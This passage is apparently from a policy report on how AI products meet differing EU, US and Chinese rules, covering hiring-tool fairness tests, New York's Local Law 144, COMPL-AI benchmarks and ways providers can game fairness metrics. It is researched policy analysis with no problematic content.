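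American products can also behave differently depending on how people access them. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures and found a clearly higher refusal rate in Gemini's consumer interface than in most other models, which it attributed to safety filters. Anyone evaluating a regional version should therefore test both the model on its own and the service its users see.

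### Hiring and medical software

Medical device makers already tend to sell one product worldwide. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, they aim to meet both European and American requirements, partly because changing a device may mean repeating expensive studies of its safety and effectiveness. The provider of the disease detector in the screening example could lower its cut-off for European hospitals in minutes, but it might then need new clinical evidence.

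European law only partly explains this tendency towards strict global versions, because American device rules are also strict. It is too early to tell whether the AI Act's definitions will have the same effect, since its duties for medical AI begin only in 2028.

Siegmann and Anderljung were less sure about hiring tools. A global recruitment platform such as LinkedIn would find separate versions expensive, but the qualities that predict success in a job may differ between countries, which gives providers a reason to train separate models anyway. pymetrics built a separate model for each client but applied the same four-fifths test to all of them, so a company can hold different models to a common standard. The Brussels effect could work the same way in hiring, with every model having to pass a European test before release.

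The AI Act's duties for hiring tools begin in December 2027, and nobody has yet compared the European and American versions of such a tool. A useful comparison would record each version's weights, cut-offs, test results and client instructions before and after that date.

An equivalent test across the EU, the United States and China is harder because few developers offer the same product in all three. Google and Meta left China, the largest Chinese developers have not signed the European code, and many companies that sell in China have separate products for it. Comparing a Chinese chatbot with an American one mixes the effects of the law with differences in data, customers and company policy. Comparing one model across several services avoids much of this problem, but is only possible for models that several companies can run.

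### Using a crosswalk to keep one compliance file

Even a provider with several versions can save work by reusing its evidence. A crosswalk, a table that matches the terms in one framework with those in another, can help. NIST's *Crosswalk*, an early draft, matches the characteristics in its AI framework with terms from four other documents, including the proposed AI Act. It pairs "Valid and Reliable" with terms that include robustness and accuracy, and "Fair – with Harmful Bias Managed" with "Non-discrimination".

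These pairings help a reader find related passages, but they omit almost everything a developer needs for a test, including the metric, the threshold and the people to test it on. They also do not show that NIST's framework is voluntary while discrimination law is binding, or where the paired terms differ in meaning. For example, European law lets an employer justify some tests that put a group at a disadvantage, but NIST's idea of fairness includes no such legal defence.

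This could mislead a provider in the 1,000-applicant example, where the screener had equal error rates for both groups but a selection-rate ratio of 0.76. A compliance officer might record the equal error rates as evidence of fairness, find "non-discrimination" in the next column and mark both requirements as met. But the ratio would still be below the American four-fifths threshold, and a European employer might still have to justify the gap.

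A crosswalk works better as an index to the evidence, with a column for what is missing. Part of the screener's file might look like this:

| Evidence | NIST characteristic | AI Act duty | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new applicants | Valid and reliable | Accuracy, Article 15 | Reasons for choosing the metric |
| Results on CVs with typing mistakes | Valid and reliable | Robustness, Article 15 | The largest acceptable drop |
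| Results of attempts to trick the screener | Secure and resilient | Cybersecurity, Article 15 | What the testers knew about the model |
| Selection rates for each group | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Data bias, Article 10 | Evidence that the score predicts job performance |

The provider runs each test once and stores the result in one place. It then adds whatever each regime requires, such as a European accuracy declaration or an American validation study. When a rule changes, the provider can look up which evidence the change affects. The index linking rules to evidence also needs updating, because NIST's draft refers to a version of the AI Act that lawmakers later amended, and NIST is revising its own framework.

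*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) proposes a more detailed mapping of the AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. It warns that its "unification is structural, not legal", so the mapping does not prove compliance. It leaves for future work the question of how much duplicated effort the mapping saves. It also says that companies that standardise on the strictest rule will spread the AI Act's requirements worldwide, but the evidence for that is mixed at best.

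### Decisions for the screener and the chatbot

A provider can meet each requirement everywhere, meet it only in the regions that impose it, or leave out the feature that triggers it. The choices for the two example products assume that their provider wants to sell in all three jurisdictions.

| Product | Requirement or feature | Choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener | Accuracy and selection rates for each group | Common floor | Clients everywhere can use the figures |
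| Screener | Coping with typing mistakes and unusual CV layouts | Common floor | Better training helps every client |
| Screener | Evidence that scores predict job performance | Regional layer | Jobs and applicants differ between labour markets |
| Screener | Use of ethnicity or disability data in bias tests | Regional layer | The EU sets special conditions for such data |
| Screener | Separate cut-offs by race or sex | No offer | US law bans them, and EU law allows them only narrowly, if at all |
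| Chatbot | Safeguards against sexual images of real people without consent | Common floor | The EU requires them, and a weaker version elsewhere could damage the provider's reputation |
| Chatbot | Resistance to jailbreaks | Common floor | The same weights face similar attacks everywhere |
| Chatbot | Chinese content rules | Regional layer, through fine-tuning | A filter alone cannot pass a test of raw output |
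| Chatbot | Ranking job applicants in the EU | No offer | The provider has not tested it for hiring |

The Chinese version of the chatbot is the most expensive regional version because the provider has to fine-tune and test a second model. If the Chinese market is not worth that cost, the provider should stay out. Using the Chinese version everywhere would save money, but users elsewhere would get evasive answers to political questions, and a US agency could ask about changes the provider made to satisfy another government. If the provider publishes its weights, it also has to decide which version to publish, since it cannot add a regional filter to other people's copies.

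A provider spends little by prohibiting a use, but the ban is hard to enforce. Siegmann and Anderljung note that OpenAI's guidelines for GPT-3, an earlier language model, prohibited applications that help determine eligibility for jobs or credit. An employer can still paste CVs into a chatbot despite such a ban. The chatbot's terms of use should therefore also warn employers that the provider has not tested it for hiring.

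## When the measured part of a rule replaces the rest

Once a provider knows which rules each version of its product must meet, it has to divide its time among the requirements. Some include a number, like the four-fifths guideline for selection rates, while others, like the duty to show that a hiring test is related to the job, do not. Those with a number are usually easier to test, so providers may concentrate on them and neglect the rest.

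### Why a number attracts effort

A provider that cares only about costs will work on a requirement when

$$pL > c$$

Here $c$ is the cost of the work, $L$ is the loss if someone proves a violation, and $p$ is the chance of that happening if the provider does nothing. Putting a number in a requirement mainly raises $p$, because anyone with the data can calculate a ratio and compare it with 0.8.

In this invented example, the provider could spend €50,000 to improve the screener's selection-rate ratio and another €50,000 to study whether its scores predict job performance. A proven failure on either would cost €500,000. If the chance of a proven failure is 40% for the ratio but only 5% for the scores, the expected losses are €200,000 and €25,000. The provider would improve the ratio but skip the study, which costs more than the expected loss, even if the scores did not predict job performance.

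Speed also matters, because an engineer can recalculate the ratio after every change to the model, while new employees have to work for months before anyone can judge their performance.

Test results sometimes show what a provider worked on. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring software, draws on research in education and science to warn that measurements become less reliable when people use them for decisions, especially near a cut-off. An auditor could therefore check how many of a provider's models score just below and just above 0.80. A provider that discards failing models will have none below 0.80 but no unusual number just above it. A provider that adjusts each failing model only until it passes will have many between 0.80 and 0.82. The auditor should retest the models in such a cluster on new data, but the cluster does not prove manipulation, because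 removing an irrelevant feature could legitimately bring a model to 0.81.

### Hiring vendors and the four-fifths guideline

Hiring software is a good place to look for this effect because the 1978 guidelines contain both a numerical threshold for selection rates and standards for showing that a test is valid.

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examined the websites of 18 companies that sold algorithmic assessments of job applicants. Fifteen mentioned bias, but only seven discussed legal compliance or unequal selection rates in their own products. Three vendors (HireVue, PredictiveHire and pymetrics) named the four-fifths guideline. All the vendors that made concrete claims about removing bias aimed for similar outcomes across groups.

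The vendors published much less about validity. Thirteen of the 18 websites had no information on it, and two more had only a claim that the company validated its assessments. Of the three vendors that named the guideline, only pymetrics offered evidence of validity, in a small case study. Good&Co published fairly rigorous studies of its personality questions, but nothing similar for the algorithm that recommended candidates for "culture fit".

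The order of proof in a disparate-impact case helps explain this imbalance. The applicant must first show a gap in selection rates, so a vendor that keeps the ratio of those rates above 0.8 makes its clients less likely to have to defend the test's validity.

Vendors can also study selection rates more easily than validity. To test validity they need a client's records, and Raghavan and colleagues note that many companies lack good data on their employees' performance.

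This evidence fits the claim that a numerical requirement draws effort away from other requirements, but it is limited. The researchers read only public material, from April 2019, and did not request product demonstrations, so they would have missed any validation studies that vendors showed clients privately. Most of the vendors made no specific claim about selection rates, so not every vendor focuses on an official number.

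### New York City's published ratios

New York City went further with Local Law 144, which makes employers publish the measurement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor calculate the selection-rate ratio, which the law calls the "impact ratio", every year by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. They must post a summary online and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the audit does not have to cover age, disability or whether the tool predicts job performance.

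Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. In late 2023, 155 student investigators for *Null Compliance* searched for them from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, including two additions from a follow-up survey of the employers. Only 11 employers had posted both. Most of the sampled employers hire Cornell University graduates, so the sample may not represent low-paid work.

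Outsiders can't tell how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this discretion "unfettered". The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Of the 26 employers that answered the study's survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

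The weighting test can produce odd results. If an employer gives the screener's score 45% of the weight and a recruiter's rating 55%, its use of the screener would normally fall outside the law. The law would cover another employer that gives the same score 40% and two other criteria 30% each, even though the score has less influence there.

Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but interviews with auditors, which *Null Compliance* cites from a companion study, suggest that the city's hiring tools do worse overall. In the auditors' experience, many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall short of four-fifths. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The study's researchers also learned of an employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, though they could not establish why.

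Employers have a financial reason to hide a poor result. According to the study, the maximum penalty for not publishing is about $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. In the formula above, publishing a ratio of 0.65 raises $p$, the chance that someone will prove a violation of federal law. The lack of a minimum ratio may therefore have made the problem worse, because employers risk a lawsuit by publishing a bad ratio but get no legal protection for publishing a good one.

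Some employers responded by giving up the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). One company in the *Null Compliance* survey used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Avoiding the tools may not make hiring fairer, because the law does not require employers to publish ratios for decisions that people make without them.

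By September 2024 about 25 companies had filed audits, and the city had taken no enforcement action. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, concluded that enforcement was ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the DCWP. The DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The DCWP agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better training for its staff.

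Nobody compared what vendors did before and after New York's law, so it is unknown whether the ratio displaced work on validity. New York's experience shows that a required measurement can fail to change a product when companies control who sees the measurement. In 2026 employers have somewhat more reason to publish, since the DCWP has promised stricter enforcement.

### Turning the AI Act into benchmarks

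COMPL-AI, a set of tests from two research institutes and the company LatticeFlow AI, is the most ambitious attempt to turn a law into numerical tests for chatbots. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) matched the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and general-purpose models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They stress that COMPL-AI is not an official test of compliance. The last column of the table gives examples of what each test can miss.

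| Idea in the Act | What COMPL-AI measures | What a good score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Whether answers stay correct when a question has spelling errors, new wording or another dialect | Faults elsewhere in the system |
| Cybersecurity | Resistance to hand-written prompts that try to override the model's instructions | Poisoned training data |
| Interpretability | Whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right | The reasons for an answer |
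| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Whether the model denies being human in 74 scenarios | Users who never ask |
| Avoiding discrimination | For example, whether guesses about a person's income depend on sex | How an employer uses the model |
| Explainability; ease of correcting an outcome | No test | Everything |

The interpretability test shows how a measurable property can be used in place of another. A chatbot that is 80% sure of its answers and right 80% of the time does well on the test. A recruiter can use that figure to decide how far to trust the chatbot, but still cannot tell a rejected applicant what counted against them. The researchers acknowledge that their measure misses part of what interpretability means, but they chose it because interpretability methods for large language models did not yet work well enough.

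They tested 12 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and converted every result to a score between 0 and 1. These models are now old, but their scores show which tests could tell products apart at the time.

| Area | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Privacy and data governance | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Transparency | 0.46 | 0.71 |
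| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The privacy scores are high partly because one of the tests did not work. It checked whether models had memorised personal data in training, detected none in any model, and so gave each a perfect score. Guldimann and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of existing benchmarks rather than to the models' privacy protection, but a provider could still truthfully advertise a score of 100%.

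The overall score is an average of the five areas, so it has the same weakness as China's average pass mark for chatbots. Mistral-7B, one of the two lowest-ranked models, scored 0.72 overall, and more than half of that came from privacy and well-being, where every model did well. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.84 overall, and would still have scored 0.70 if its fairness score had been zero.

A provider that wanted to raise its overall score would therefore look for the easiest improvement. Adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as AI-generated, would raise the score because all 12 models scored zero on that requirement, while giving users clearer explanations would not, because explainability has no test.

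The researchers expected the AI Act to make providers pay more attention to robustness and fairness, which they thought had suffered from a focus on capabilities. They did not test whether providers changed anything in response to COMPL-AI. LatticeFlow AI later ran the tests on smaller "distilled" versions of DeepSeek's models. According to Silicon Canals' *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models*, a copy of a press release, these models were strong at avoiding toxic language but weak on cybersecurity and bias. Avoiding toxic language was among the easiest requirements to meet in 2024, so the other two results are more useful to buyers.

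### Bias tests that models have nearly solved

Developers also choose bias tests for their own system cards, the reports they publish with new models. In 2025 the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both included BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes that is also part of COMPL-AI. Some BBQ questions give too little information to answer. For example, one might mention a man and a woman at an engineering firm and ask which of them is bad at maths. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. Others supply the missing fact, and the model has to use it even if the resulting answer fits a stereotype.

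Claude Opus 4 answered more than 99% of the first kind correctly, which left almost no room for improvement. A model that always replied "I can't tell" would score 100% on them but get every question of the second kind wrong. Developers should therefore report both results, as these two cards did. Neither result would show whether a chatbot ranks men's CVs above women's, because BBQ contains no ranking tasks.

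Both cards also included jailbreak resistance tests, but those tests do not measure how well a model handles typos or unfamiliar dialects.

Testing for political bias became more prominent after the July 2025 order on neutrality in the models that US agencies buy. In October 2025 OpenAI published an evaluation with about 500 prompts, some of them emotionally charged, on 100 topics. It graded answers for five kinds of bias, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. That figure is a share of all answers, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 100 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

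Anthropic followed in November 2025 with a test of 1,350 pairs of requests for help, written from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Because a version of Claude did the grading, outsiders have reason to repeat the test with other graders.

The timing suggests that the order encouraged these publications, but does not establish that it caused them. OpenAI had already included objectivity in its public guidelines for its models in February 2025, and the companies also had customers across the political spectrum. In December 2025, after both evaluations, the government published a detailed memorandum on the order that includes pairs of prompts as one way to test for bias. Developers may therefore also have helped determine what officials now consider measurable.

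### How to pass without improving

A provider can improve a fairness result without making its product any fairer. It may not even know that it is doing so.

One way is to choose a favourable test set. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) use the title term, short for "discrimination hacking", to mean picking a model because it looks fair on one particular sample. They trained and tested four types of model on ten different splits of mortgage data from Boston, using software meant to reduce the gap between men's and women's selection rates. Logistic regression had an average gap of 20 percentage points, about twice as large as the others. But on one split its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A lender that reported only that split would have made the type of model with the largest average gap look the fairest.

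Location can affect the gap as much as the split does. In another experiment, the researchers trained and tested models in central Boston, then applied them to a more rural area nearby. The gap for logistic regression grew from 8.7 to 30.6 points, and the model that looked fairest in the city was not the fairest in the rural area.

Repeated testing makes it more likely that a system will pass by luck. The screener in the 1,000-applicant example has a selection-rate ratio of 0.76. If its provider tests it on 200 people from each group, the measured ratio has about a one in three chance of reaching 0.80. If the provider tries ten separate test sets of that size, the chance that at least one gives a passing ratio is about 98%. With 5,000 people from each group, the chance of a pass is only about 1% for a single test and about 12% for at least one of ten.

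A provider can also choose favourable groups or metrics. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) distinguishes "intra-metric" hacking, which keeps the metric but changes which groups the test compares, from "inter-metric" hacking, which searches for a metric that gives a good result and leaves out the others. For example, the provider of the same screener could truthfully report its equal error rates without mentioning the ratio.

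Local Law 144 lets an auditor omit a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for small groups are unreliable. The audits in *Null Compliance* omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups. Dividing people into smaller groups causes more omissions. A racial group that makes up 3% of applicants appears in the table by race, but if half of them are women, the men and women each make up 1.5% and can be left out of the table that combines race and sex. The statistical reason is sound, but auditors could often get enough data by combining several years.

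The law's metric for tools that give a score, which compares the share of each group scoring above the median, has another weakness. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that neither this metric nor the average score used in an earlier draft reliably detects bias, because both ignore how scores are spread out. The researchers work for Holistic AI, a company that sells bias audits. For example, if 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, the published ratio is 1.0, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and 150 of them are men, the interview rate is 5% for women and 15% for men, a ratio of 0.33.

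COMPL-AI's code and most of its benchmarks are public, so a provider could also train its model on the questions about income and sex until the answers no longer differed, without changing how the model responds to a question about who deserves a promotion. However, publishing the questions lets other researchers check that they are sensible.

An employer can also avoid the test altogether by describing its tool as outside the law, as many in New York may have done. Sometimes, though, the fault lies in the test itself, as in COMPL-AI's privacy test. Auditors can look for these signs:

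| How the product passes | Sign to look for | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| A favourable test set | The result changes sharply with a new random split, year or region | Report the average and range over many splits; fix the test plan in advance |
| Favourable groups or metrics | Missing groups, or a metric that changes from one report to the next | Publish the counts for each group and several measures |
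| Training on known questions | A much lower score on new questions of the same kind | Hidden questions that the assessor regularly replaces |
| Calling the tool advisory | Recruiters almost never interview anyone with a low score | Compare scores with decisions; make employers record why a tool is exempt |
| A test that detects nothing | Every product gets a perfect score | Try the test on a model with a known fault |

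The last countermeasure takes little effort. Before using a privacy test, an assessor could train a small model on invented names and addresses until it repeats them. If the test doesn't detect this, the assessor should not use it on other models. For a bias test, the assessor could use a model trained to prefer men.

Hidden questions work less well over time because a provider that submits many versions of a model can learn from the scores which changes help, even if it never sees the questions. Black and colleagues therefore suggest updating the hidden data regularly or using several test sets. They also propose that regulators test lending models on hypothetical borrowers that the lender has not seen, much as regulators test banks against hypothetical financial crises.

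Fixing the test plan in advance makes it harder to report only the best of ten results. A provider would record which data, groups and metrics it will use, then report any other tests separately. This depends on the provider's honesty, because it could run the tests first and write the plan afterwards. An outside auditor who holds the test data would be a better safeguard.

None of these measures replaces checking the product in use. Some models that pymetrics tested before release, for example, still showed adverse impact on real applicants. A provider can find such problems only if employers send back their results, so contracts should require this. Black and colleagues suggest that vendors with varied clients also give those clients a simple tool for testing fairness on their own data.

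Black and colleagues add a legal argument for stricter testing. American courts have long required people who allege discrimination to show that a gap is not just the result of chance. The researchers think a company claiming its model is fair should face similar scrutiny. That seems reasonable, since the company can run as many tests as it likes before making the claim.

### When a crude number is better than a vague duty

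Numerical requirements are still useful to lawmakers despite these problems. The New York comptroller could find fault with the DCWP's reviews because Local Law 144 specifies what an audit must contain, and a missing ratio is easy to spot. If the law had only required employers to use hiring tools "responsibly", the two offices could have disagreed indefinitely about whether anyone had broken it.

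A vague duty can also end up as paperwork. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems into 87 requirements. It classifies only 27 as directly addressing risks specific to AI, such as biased data or a lack of robustness. Another 40 concern a provider's procedures, including all 18 requirements in Article 9, on risk management, and 20 concern documents. The four people who sorted the requirements all worked in AI engineering or research, and lawyers might have classified some requirements differently.

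Procedures can still improve a product, because a provider that seriously looks for risks under Article 9 may find problems that no benchmark covers, such as recruiters who trust the screener too much. But it is much easier for an official to confirm that a risk register exists than to confirm that anyone used it to change the model. Documents can therefore replace the rest of a rule just as a number can, and a buyer may learn even less from them than from a ratio of 0.65, which at least shows that something may be wrong.

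pymetrics offers some evidence that a threshold can influence a product, because the company rejected models that fell below four-fifths. Nobody knows how large the gaps would have been without the threshold, but it is hard to see how an instruction to "be fair" would have given the company's data scientists a reason to reject a particular model.

How much harm a numerical threshold causes depends largely on how people use it. The four-fifths threshold works well as a reason to check whether a test is valid, because it helps officials decide where to look first. It causes problems when developers treat 0.8 as the goal and do nothing more once they reach it.

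New York could adopt a similar approach by requiring employers to send every audit to the DCWP, including those with poor results, and to report tools they consider exempt. If a tool had a low ratio, the city could also require the employer to show that the tool predicts job performance. The city would need more staff, and employers would probably object to handing over evidence that an applicant might later use in court. Lawmakers could ease this concern by limiting how others may use the reports, but that would also make it harder for rejected applicants to prove discrimination.
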